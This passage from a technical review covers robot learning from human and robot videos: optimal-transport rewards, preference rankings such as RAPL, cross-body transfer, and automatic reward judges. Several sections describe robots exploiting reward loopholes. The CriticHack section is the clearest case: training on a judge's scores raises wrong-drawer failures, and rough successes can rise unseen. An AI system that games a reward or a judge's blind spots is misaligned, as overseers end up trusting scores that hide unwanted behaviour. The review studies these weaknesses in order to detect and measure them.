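Little of the human manner carries over to the robot, however. During training, Liu and Song resample the human images and hand movements to match the robot's timing. This replaces the person's pace with that of a teleoperated robot, including the operator's hesitations. The human recordings also have no equivalent of the gripper's width, so training ignores that dimension in the human data, and the robot learns when and how far to close its gripper from robot recordings alone.

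The discarded pace can still be recovered from the time-warping path, which shows how many human frames correspond to each stretch of robot video. These ratios show in which phases the person was much faster than the robot and in which only slightly faster. Oh and colleagues divided their recordings into phases and used the same kind of ratio to set a robot's tempo. A method like BATCH could supply the ratios without dividing the recordings into phases, though Liu and Song don't use it for this.

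Any kind of alignment needs stages that both bodies go through. Liu and Song expect their method to struggle when people and robots use substantially different strategies or do things in a different order. The pens are an example. When a gripper returns for its third pen, no frame in the video of the hand scooping up the pens shows two in the cup and three on the table.

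## Rewards that match whole executions and user preferences

A progress reward compares each scene only with the finished task. Other rewards compare the robot's whole movement with a whole demonstration, so if a person carries a cup around a laptop, both the frames beside the laptop and the final frame affect the reward. Many of these rewards use *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving its mass as little as possible.

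### Transport between two videos

As in XIRL, an encoder turns each frame into an embedding, so a video of T frames becomes T points, each with weight 1/T. A *coupling* μ is a plan for moving the weight of the robot's frames onto the demonstration's frames, where μ(t, t′) is the amount moved from robot frame t to demonstration frame t′. The plan must move all the weight of every robot frame, and the amount that reaches each demonstration frame must equal that frame's weight. Each unit of weight moved from t to t′ incurs a penalty c(t, t′), the distance between the two embeddings.

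Optimal transport finds the coupling with the lowest total cost. The reward for the robot's frame t is its part of that cost, with a minus sign:

r(t) = −Σ c(t, t′) μ(t, t′), summed over all frames t′ of the demonstration.

Suppose a person lowers a glass onto a table, and the glass's height above the table in five successive frames is 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 cm. For simplicity, the embedding is just the height.

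| Robot's movement | Height in each frame (cm) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the person | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Quick, then still | 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 |
| Half the speed | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Down at once, then back up | 4, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |

The quick movement has three-fifths of its weight at height 0, while the demonstration has only one-fifth there. Moving the surplus to other heights accounts for most of the transport cost. The transport reward is therefore higher for the gentle movement, whereas a progress reward is higher for the quick one.

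Transport preserves the share of time that the robot spends in each kind of state, but ignores the order of the states and the total duration, as the last two rows of the table show. A robot that bangs the glass down and lifts it again gets a perfect score because the glass passes through the same five heights.

Preserving shares of time is not always right either. In the earlier jug example, pouring should take 59% of the robot's time instead of the person's 75%. Transport counts that difference as an error, because 16% of the weight has to move from reaching and returning to pouring. It also preserves accidents of the recording, such as the wait at the start of the human videos in RH20T. A robot rewarded for matching a typical video would score highest by waiting for almost a third of its time.

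Whoever sets up the training determines the absolute pace. If the robot has ten frames instead of five to lower the glass, the movement with the highest reward is half as fast.

### Restoring the order

*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) points out that optimal transport ignores the order of a demonstration's frames. It tries to restore that order by letting each robot frame match only demonstration frames with nearby numbers, which assumes that the robot works at about the demonstrator's pace. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which a slow robot that never reaches the later stages earns a higher reward than one that completes the task. Dynamic time warping, which BATCH uses to align recordings, keeps the stages in order, but a robot that gets stuck at the second stage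 can earn as high a reward as one that goes through them all.

Huey and colleagues propose a reward that tracks how much of the demonstration the robot has covered in order. Let P(t, j) be close to 1 when the robot's frame t looks like the demonstration's frame j, and close to 0 when it looks very different. Then

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j)

estimates the probability that the robot has covered the first j frames in order by time t. The reward is high only when the robot has covered everything before the last frame and the current scene looks like the last frame. The researchers tested this reward on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, using demonstrations whose timing did not match the robot's. Robots trained with it earned an average of 0.50 on a scale where the expert earns 1, compared with 0.11 for the best method that matches single frames.

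This reward would give little to the robot that bangs the glass down, but it does not preserve pace. Suppose the person spends two frames at each height, ten in all. A robot that copies this exactly has the glass on the table for the last two frames. One that moves twice as fast still covers every height in order, but has the glass on the table for six frames and collects the full reward in each. Restoring the order this way therefore makes the reward favor haste again.

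Transport rewards also have a practical weakness. *TimeRewarder*'s experiments suggest that they rely on the robot and the demonstrator starting from nearly identical scenes, which rarely happens in an ordinary kitchen.

### Training the features on a user's rankings

What transport preserves also depends on the encoder. If the embedding doesn't encode a vase, a tray that nearly touches the vase has the same embedding as one that passes at a safe distance, so the transport distance between them is zero.

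Tian, Xu and colleagues therefore use people's feedback to train the encoder in *What Matters to You?* (2023). They imagine a robot cleaning a kitchen counter for someone who wants cups moved one at a time, food scraps pushed together in large groups, and the expensive espresso machine left alone. A picture of the clean counter shows none of these preferences about manner.

Their method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), asks a user to rank three videos at a time. Call them i, j and k, from best to worst. Training adjusts the encoder to increase

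e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k))),

where d is the transport cost between two videos. If j and k are both at a distance of 2 from i, the expression equals 0.5. If the encoder changes so that j is at a distance of 1 and k at 3, it rises to 0.88. To achieve this, the encoder has to respond to something that distinguishes k from the other two, such as how close the tray comes to the vase. The encoder then stays fixed, and the robot earns the transport reward for matching whichever of ten good demonstrations is closest to its own movement.

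The formula assumes that a video the user likes more is also more similar to the best one, which isn't always true. Suppose the best video shows a slow pass far from the vase, and the user ranks a fast, distant pass above a slow, close one. The encoder learns to treat the fast pass as nearly ideal, although the user may dislike both and mind the speed less than the closeness.

Tian and colleagues first tried RAPL in X-MAGICAL, the block-pushing simulation that XIRL uses. In one task, the user wants the robot and the block it pushes to stay out of an off-limits zone. In the other, the user wants two blocks pushed to the goal together instead of one at a time. A program stood in for the user and ranked videos by a score computed with a formula. For the off-limits task, the formula subtracts the block's distance from the goal from the score, and another 2 points whenever the block is too close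 to the zone.

A progress reward trained by cycle-consistency gave high scores to videos that the simulated user disliked, as long as the blocks approached the goal. RAPL gave those videos low scores. Robots trained with RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time in the off-limits task and 60% in the pushing task, roughly as often as robots trained directly on the user's formula. RAPL used 150 rankings, while the progress reward used 500 demonstrations.

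The difference was larger when a simulated Franka arm had to push two objects together. It succeeded about 70% of the time with RAPL and at most about 10% with the alternatives. Some alternatives also used transport, but with encoders trained in other ways, so transport alone was not enough. Tian and colleagues explain that an encoder trained by cycle-consistency measures only progress. If the robot pushes only one object towards the goal, the scene looks closer to finished and the reward rises, even though the user wanted both objects to move together.

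Another alternative learned a reward directly from the same 150 rankings, without transport. It had done nearly as well as RAPL at scoring videos in X-MAGICAL, but it failed on the Franka. Its encoder responded to the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's responded mainly to the objects, the points of contact and the goal. Doubling the number of rankings helped it only slightly, whereas RAPL still reached about 45% with 25 rankings.

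Training an encoder on rankings may not be enough without transport either. Mattson and colleagues used the same kind of three-way ranking in XTriplets but scored a scene by its plain distance from the goal, and an agent with a new body learned poorly from the resulting reward. They suggest that the missing transport could be the reason, but their recordings also included failures, which could be the cause instead.

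### Moving the reward to another body

In the RAPL experiments described so far, the robot in the ranked videos was also the one that learned from the reward. Tian and colleagues then gave the reward to other bodies without further training:

| Preference | Body in the ranked videos | Body that learned | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the zone | Short stick | Gripper | Similar to training on the user's formula |
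| Push together | Short stick | Medium stick | About 80% |
| Push together | Franka arm | Kuka arm | Similar to training on the user's formula |

With the same reward, the medium stick did better than the short stick (80% compared with 60%). This makes sense because the short stick is so small that it struggles to keep two blocks together. The reward had captured what the simulated user wanted rather than how well the short stick could do it.

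*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, reports how closely the learned rewards followed the user's formula over the course of a video. It uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. RAPL's correlation averaged 0.59 on the Franka and 0.47 on the Kuka. The reward learned directly from rankings averaged 0.38 and 0.31, and none of the other transport rewards in the comparison exceeded 0.19 on either arm. RAPL's correlations are moderate, but the Kuka still learned the task.

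These are better tests of manner than XIRL's, because the simulated user objected to some ways of finishing the task. But they mostly don't cover the hard case, where the right manner depends on the body. Staying out of a zone is right for both a stick and a gripper. Pushing objects together is efficient for a wide stick or a robot arm that can sweep two objects along. It could be a poor choice for the X-MAGICAL gripper, which moves one block at a time, but Tian and colleagues never transferred this preference to it. If they had, the reward would probably have penalised the gripper whenever it left one block behind to fetch the other. A user who wanted the blocks pushed together only to save time would not want that penalty.

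The videos also showed robots rather than people. One advantage is that rankings of a robot's movements don't reflect how a human elbow bends. But it is still unclear whether the method works on human videos, which Tian and colleagues said in 2023 remained to be tested. If the best videos all showed human hands and the worst all showed grippers, the encoder could match the rankings by learning to recognise skin. Including good and bad examples from each body would help to prevent this.

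Ignoring the robot arm probably helps RAPL transfer, but it could also limit which preferences transfer. If users ranked feeding robots by whether the arm blocked their view, the encoder would have to respond to the arm, and RAPL might then give a bulkier arm a lower reward even when it blocked nothing.

### Twenty rankings on a real robot

In the 2024 study, Tian and colleagues also tested RAPL on a physical Franka arm with a real user. The arm had learned three tasks from 100 demonstrations each, some good and some bad. The user wanted it to lift a cup by the handle without touching the inside, pick up a bag of chips by its edges without crushing them, and hold a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl.

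The user ranked 20 sets of videos per task. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings, used it to produce 200 artificial rankings, and fine-tuned the robot's policy on those. Collecting 200 rankings from a person would have taken about a day per task. The user then judged the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 arrangements of each task. The table gives the share judged good.

| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
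|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chip bag | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With 15 trials per score, a difference of 0.1 is one or two trials, so RAPL and the 100 hand-made rankings did about equally well on the cup and the bag. The improvement over the original policy is more convincing because it appears in all three tasks. RAPL did worst on the fork, where the user cared about both the grasp and the height of release.

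These tests all used the same robot, so they show that a few rankings can teach manner, but not that the manner carries over to a different body. For example, the user wanted the water kept clean, and for this gripper that meant using the cup's handle. A robot with wider jaws could keep the water just as clean by grasping the outside of the cup. Rankings of the Franka's videos don't show whether the user would accept that, because whenever the Franka used the handle, it also left the inside of the cup untouched.

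### Transport that ignores style

The same mathematics can serve the opposite purpose. In *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024) want a robot to watch a person do several kitchen tasks and then do the same tasks in its own way, ignoring whether the person used both hands or did two things at once.

The RHyME method starts with long robot recordings and a separate collection of short human clips that are not paired with them. It cuts each robot recording into pieces and uses optimal transport to find the most similar human clip for each piece, even if the two differ in length. It then joins those clips into an imagined human demonstration that matches the robot recording. By training on these pairs, the robot learns to turn a new human video into actions.

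In simulation, the demonstrator was a sphere that moved objects in increasingly unfamiliar ways. In the hardest version, it did two tasks at once. RHyME completed 53% of the tasks shown, compared with 1% for an earlier method that relied on single frames looking alike. Matching clips by cycle-consistency worked less well than transport. When the demonstrator moves a kettle and switches on a light at the same time, one frame corresponds to two separate moments in the robot's recording. Cycling back can land on the wrong moment, while transport can divide the frame's weight between the two.

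On a real robot, RHyME completed 67% of the tasks in new combinations shown by a person, and the earlier method 33%.

In one of the simulated versions, the demonstrator lifts and carries an object that the robot drags. RHyME aims to treat these as the same task, which is right if the demonstrator lifts the object only because that is natural with hands, but wrong if the owner doesn't want the table scratched. RAPL could learn to separate the two if a user ranked dragging below lifting. The transport calculation only adds up the differences that the encoder registers, so it can't determine whether a difference in manner matters.

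Kedia and colleagues train a policy rather than a reward, and the policy's actions all come from recordings of the robot. A preference shown in the human video can therefore affect which task the robot does next, but it has little influence on how the robot does it.

### Preferences with names

A ranking shows which video someone prefers but not why. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name their own criteria, such as speed, carefulness or hygiene, and say which of two videos is better on each. In one video, a robot might serve toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other, it might use a spatula but drop the toast. People find it hard to say which is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic. For the toast task, people made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of videos, using 41 different names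 for their criteria.

The reward model takes a video and a written criterion, scores successively longer parts of the video, and adds up the scores. Unlike XIRL's encoder, it can therefore account for speed and the order of events. The policy trains on recordings of all qualities and their scores on each criterion, and users can later request high scores on the criteria they choose.

Across four tasks on a real Franka arm, the method beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points. When setting a table, robots trained only on success or failure learned where everything went but often dropped the plates. In the training data for a simulated task, a nut went quickly onto the left peg but slowly onto the right one. The trained policy put the nut on the right peg faster than it was placed there in any recording.

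Separate scores could be useful when the body changes. A designer could require the same carefulness from a slower robot while letting it move at its own speed, which a single overall score doesn't allow. Torne and colleagues used only one type of real robot, so they did not test this. A model that learned to score carefulness on a Franka might also score a softer arm incorrectly, because a softer arm can bump into things harmlessly.

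Naming a preference can also let a robot apply it to another task. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, teach a policy to follow requests, such as to grasp low or take a wide path around an obstacle. The same model learns to recognise these styles in recordings, and labels any unlabelled demonstrations of a new task before the policy trains on them.

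In one test, a real robot learned to pass near or far from an obstacle while carrying objects, then had to do the same while pushing a bowl. It followed the request in all 20 trials. In a second test, it went from air hockey to billiards. Across both tests, it followed 37 of 40 requests, compared with 21 for a version trained without the labels.

The simulations show that a robot can easily lose a preference it has already learned. Before training on the new tasks, the policy followed 80% of requests about where to place an object and 88% of those about how high to grasp it. After training on demonstrations that mixed both styles without labeling them, it followed 52% and 50%, which is no better than guessing. When the demonstrations had the model's own labels, the policy followed 83% and 90%. Large collections of human video also mix many manners without labeling them, so training on these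 videos could erase a preference in the same way.

Hong and colleagues changed the task but not the robot's body, and some of their definitions would suit a new body better than others. They define a low grasp as one at 20–30% of the object's height, which means the same for any gripper. But in the simulations, a path counts as wide if it deviates from a straight line by more than about 15 cm, which might be more than a slim arm needs and too little for a bulky one.

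*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does change the body, and it uses transport to carry over the preferences themselves. Ordinary transport needs a distance between a point in one set and a point in the other, which is hard to define when two robots have different joints and sensors, so *PrefO2O* uses a variant that compares distances within each set. Each point represents a pair of movements by the same robot, and people have said which movement they prefer in the first robot's pairs. If two pairs are far apart for the first robot, their counterparts should be far apart for the second. A weighted vote of the matching pairs from the first robot then decides which movement is labeled as preferred in each of the second robot's pairs.

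The first robot needed only 100 human judgements per task, and the second needed none. Performance was 5 to 15 percentage points lower with preferences from a different robot than with preferences from the same one. The tasks also differed, so the change of body may not account for the whole drop.

Wang and colleagues expect people to favour efficient approaches and stable handling whatever the task. But they measured whether the robots succeeded and checked the transferred labels against each task's own reward, so the results don't show whether a preference for gentle handling would carry over. Labels that favour efficiency may also transfer poorly, because an efficient path for one arm can be awkward for another.

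Corrections also express preferences about manner. The people who pushed the robot's arm in the study by Losey and colleagues, and the users who spoke to the washing robot in *PrioriTouch*, were reacting to the robot's own body, so their feedback didn't include any human posture that had to be removed. A correction can carry over to any other arm if the first robot stores it as "keep the cup below 20 cm", but not if it stores it as "turn the third joint less".

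## Judging whether the right manner carried over

Researchers usually judge a robot by how often it succeeds. In Sarusi's cup experiment, two policies succeeded in every trial, so their success rates didn't show that one squeezed the cup about twice as hard as the other.

### Grading successful runs

In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined what success rates leave out. They tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Each model attempted four tasks in simulation, in 500 scenes per task. The simulator checked only a few facts about the scene. For example, it counted picking up an object as a success if the robot lifted the right object at least 2 cm for five frames in a row.

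Two engineers then graded all 908 successes as high, medium or low quality, and a third person settled disagreements. To earn the top grade for picking up an object, the robot had to go straight to it and lift it without hesitating or dropping it. Long delays and repeated drops earned the lowest grade. The table shows how many of each model's successes the engineers rated high quality.

| Task | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA |
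|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 18 of 32 | 51 of 161 | 132 of 191 |
| Move one object near another | 7 of 69 | 16 of 60 | 55 of 104 |
| Put one object in another | 5 of 9 | 25 of 72 | 24 of 42 |
| Put one object on another | 2 of 6 | 39 of 93 | 30 of 69 |
| All tasks | 32 of 116 | 131 of 386 | 241 of 406 |

π0 and SpatialVLA succeeded about equally often, but 59% of SpatialVLA's successes earned the top grade, compared with 34% of π0's. When moving one object near another, OpenVLA succeeded more often than π0 but had fewer than half as many high-quality successes.

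The grades mainly measure clumsiness. Drops and collisions are bad whatever the robot's body, so these criteria don't favour human anatomy. But they leave out force and could penalise caution. A slight pause while moving an object can lower the grade to medium, so a robot that deliberately slows down beside a glass might score worse than one that rushes past it.

Valle and colleagues also looked for automatic measures that match the engineers' judgments. The most consistent was how steadily the gripper's velocity changed, though the agreement varied with the task and the model. The measures did not adequately capture whether an object ended up the right way round, which matters for an open bottle of water. The researchers support another measure, which penalises jerk, by citing evidence that people minimise jerk when they move. That evidence is about human arms, so it doesn't show that the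 smoothest movement is best for a robot.

### Rating how well a robot imitates

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, had people compare robots with a human demonstration. Their benchmark has four levels, in which the robot's scene differs more and more from the person's. If the person makes tea with a tea bag, the robot may find:

- the same objects in the same places;
- the same objects in different places;
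- loose tea leaves instead of the bag;
- only matcha powder, which it has to mix rather than steep.

Raters watch the human video alongside two robots' attempts in the same scene, without knowing which models controlled the robots or which level they are seeing. They judge whether each attempt succeeded, rate the imitation from 0 to 10, and choose the better attempt. A score of 2 means "minimal intent understanding", 5 means "partial imitation, no adaptation", and 8 means good imitation with minor errors. Ten volunteers made 20,000 comparisons.

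The test covered nine models, some in several versions. On unfamiliar tasks, without further training, the best version succeeded in 13% of simulated attempts. On a real two-armed robot, where raters judged success, the best of four models reached 29%. After further training with ten robot demonstrations per task, the four models' average success rate was 42% on the first two levels, 39% on the third and 29% on the fourth. Their imitation ratings were about 6.2 on the first three levels and 5.6 on the last.

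These ratings are weak evidence about manner. The scale's descriptions don't mention grip, pace or care. In simulation, average ratings also closely followed the share of subgoals the robots completed, with a correlation of 0.86. An individual rating may still reflect manner, but it doesn't show whether a robot lost a point for haste, a spill or an odd-looking elbow.

The first level could even reward body artifacts, because the robot is supposed to reproduce the person's motion as closely as the scene allows. At the second level, similar motion is not supposed to count, but the raters don't know which level they are judging. Zhou and colleagues decided against an automatic measure of path similarity because human and robot bodies differ, leaving no clear standard of comparison.

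The benchmark varies the scene while keeping the difference between the person's body and the robot's roughly constant. It therefore can't show whether manner carries over when the body changes. The researchers suggest that future benchmarks vary both.

One existing check of whether a robot uses a human video could be adapted to study manner. The check replaces the video with one of a similar but different task and leaves the robot's scene unchanged. One leading model's success rate fell from 81% to 31%, so the model was evidently using the video. Replacing a video of someone doing a task carefully with one of someone doing the same task hastily would show whether a robot also uses the person's manner.

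### Automatic judges

A robot that learns by trial and error may make thousands of attempts, too many for people to grade, so researchers train models to do it.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score progress over a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the final state meets every requirement of the task, so the score measures the outcome. In the training data, every successful demonstration from the main source got a 5, however clumsy it was. The researchers created negative examples by pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions or by cutting the videos short. Neither technique produces an example of a robot completing a task clumsily.

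On 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot, with scores that people had checked, the judge's average error was 0.67 points, the lowest of 22 models. Training a real robot arm with the judge's scores raised its success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. None of these tests concerned force, pace or care.

Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, trained judges to detect finer details, such as a gripper being a millimetre out of place. The judge picks which of two images shows more progress. It learned from successful and failed attempts that began in the same arrangement, and chose correctly 93.6% of the time on simulated kitchen tasks and 90.0% on real ones. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 scored about 55% on both, where guessing would score 50%.

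These details affect the judge's assessment only through their effect on success. It can't detect force, and two still images give it little information about speed. When it helps a robot choose between movements, it compares predicted images of where each would end after the same number of steps. A gentle movement would usually have made less progress by then, so the judge would probably choose a quicker one.

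The broadest comparison so far is by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They tested 27 judges, including some that score progress and others that score success, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The tests cover four situations that could fool a judge:

- The robot makes the right motion without the right effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
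- It handles an object successfully but puts it in the wrong place.
- It achieves something and then undoes it.
- The camera doesn't show the result.

The best judges ranked finished attempts well, but none reliably detected setbacks. The smaller version of *RoboReward* detected 4% of the moments when a task went backwards. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best judges overall, detected 36% when it compared pairs of images. When a task stalled or went backwards, most judges' scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

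None of the four situations tests force, pace or care, but several results bear on them. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf. Two of the nine judges whose scores the researchers plotted gave a higher score at the end than before the shelf fell. A judge that misses a falling shelf is unlikely to detect rough handling. A camera almost never shows grip force directly, yet none of the judges could report that it lacked the evidence to decide. Some judges estimate how many seconds a task still needs, and Liang and colleagues note that a slow but correct robot needs more seconds to finish than a fast one at the same stage.

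Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, come closer to testing care. They found that three leading reward models gave too much credit to unsafe interactions, poor execution and shortcuts that human evaluators would penalise. They attribute this to a shortage of recordings of bad behaviour. Adding even a modest amount of such data brought the scores closer to human preferences, so automatic judges can apparently learn something about care from enough examples of careless behaviour.

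### Training on a judge's blind spot

A judge's mistakes matter more when a robot trains on the judge's scores. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer as the judge. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials after training with Robometer.

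Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain that an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the attempts it can replace. Their training method penalises the robot for straying far from its initial behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies each attempt's probability by e^(score/β), where β grows with the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

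They tested this rule on mistakes about objects, but it should apply to rough handling too. Suppose that 10% of a robot's attempts are careful successes, 10% are rough successes and 80% are failures. The judge gives both kinds of success the same score, and training on that score multiplies the odds of each relative to failure by eight. Each of the three outcomes then makes up a third of the attempts. Someone tracking only the success rate would see it rise from 20% to 67%, but would miss that rough successes had also risen, from 10% to 33% of attempts.

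Designers could look for this problem before training. People would label a sample of the robot's initial successes as careful or rough, and the designers would check whether the judge scores the careful ones higher.

### A test with two bodies

To separate preference from anatomy, a test has to vary the wish and the body independently. The RAPL experiments moved a preference from one robot to another, but the user was usually a program and the ranked videos showed robots. A test with human demonstrations could use the wish that nobody carry anything over a laptop:

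1. Film people moving a full cup across a desk where their easiest route passes over the laptop. Each person does this twice, once after hearing that the owner wants nothing carried over the laptop and once after hearing that the laptop is broken and nobody minds.
2. Use the same learning method to train two robots on each set of films. One robot has a human-like arm and hand, and the other has a two-jaw gripper on an arm with different joints.
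3. Arrange each robot's desk so that its own easiest route also passes over the laptop.
4. Show raters the results in random order, without saying which films the robot learned from. Ask them separately whether the robot respected the wish and how human its movement looked.

In the three-cost model, the two sets of films have the same T and B_person but a different P, so people move differently because of the wish. The difference in movement still partly reflects human anatomy, because a person who goes around the laptop also moves their elbow differently. The second robot helps show whether the learning method learned the detour or just the arm movement that produced it.

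| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both robots avoid the laptop, but only after learning from films with the wish | The wish carried over |
| Both robots avoid the laptop whichever films they learned from | They had some other reason to avoid it |
| Only the human-like robot avoids the laptop, and only after films with the wish | The method may have copied arm movements that the other robot could not reproduce |
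| Neither robot avoids the laptop, but the human-like one moves very much like a person | Anatomy carried over and the wish did not |

Films without the wish are essential for comparison, because the robot may behave the same way after learning from them. If the gripper robot avoids the laptop in 85% of runs after learning from films with the wish, and in 80% after learning from films without it, the wish accounts for only 5 percentage points. With 20 runs in each condition, that is a difference of one run, which could easily be chance.

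Raters need to know what to look for. *FARPLS* (2024) reports that people comparing videos of robots can overlook less obvious features and tire when judging many pairs. In its study of 42 people, those whose system highlighted unusual moments noticed more relevant details and labelled more consistently than those using a conventional interface. In this test, the video could pause when the cup comes closest to the laptop. Raters should also judge whether the robot fulfils the wish without seeing the human film, because they might otherwise reward the robot for resembling the person.

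Asking separate questions need not take longer. Torne and colleagues found that people gave each label about 1.85 times as fast when judging one named criterion at a time as when giving an overall preference. As the robot got better at folding shorts, people paid less attention to the overall fold and more to wrinkles and alignment. So a fixed list of questions could miss faults that people notice only once the larger ones are gone.

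Raters can't see some kinds of manner, such as how gently a robot grips a cup. To judge that, researchers would have to fit the cup with force sensors and compare each robot's force with the minimum its own gripper needs to hold the cup.

### Why human likeness is a misleading score

If raters judged only human likeness, they would give higher scores to robots with body artifacts, because a robot looks most human when it behaves as if it had a human body.

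Suppose the human-like robot carries the cup over the laptop with a naturally bent elbow, and raters give it 9 out of 10 for human likeness. The gripper robot carries the cup around the laptop, folding its arm in a way no person could, and gets a 3. The human-like robot scores higher even though it ignored the owner's wish to keep the cup from passing over the laptop. Training on these ratings would also encourage robots to bend their elbows even when doing so wastes energy.

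People may still want a robot to move like a person for its own sake, and researchers can test this by asking people who work beside the robot. Raters should score human likeness separately from how well the robot protects the laptop, so that a natural-looking elbow can't make up for a cup carried over the keyboard. Raters may also call a robot human-like just because it has a hand with fingers, so it is safer to compare likeness ratings only between runs of the same robot.
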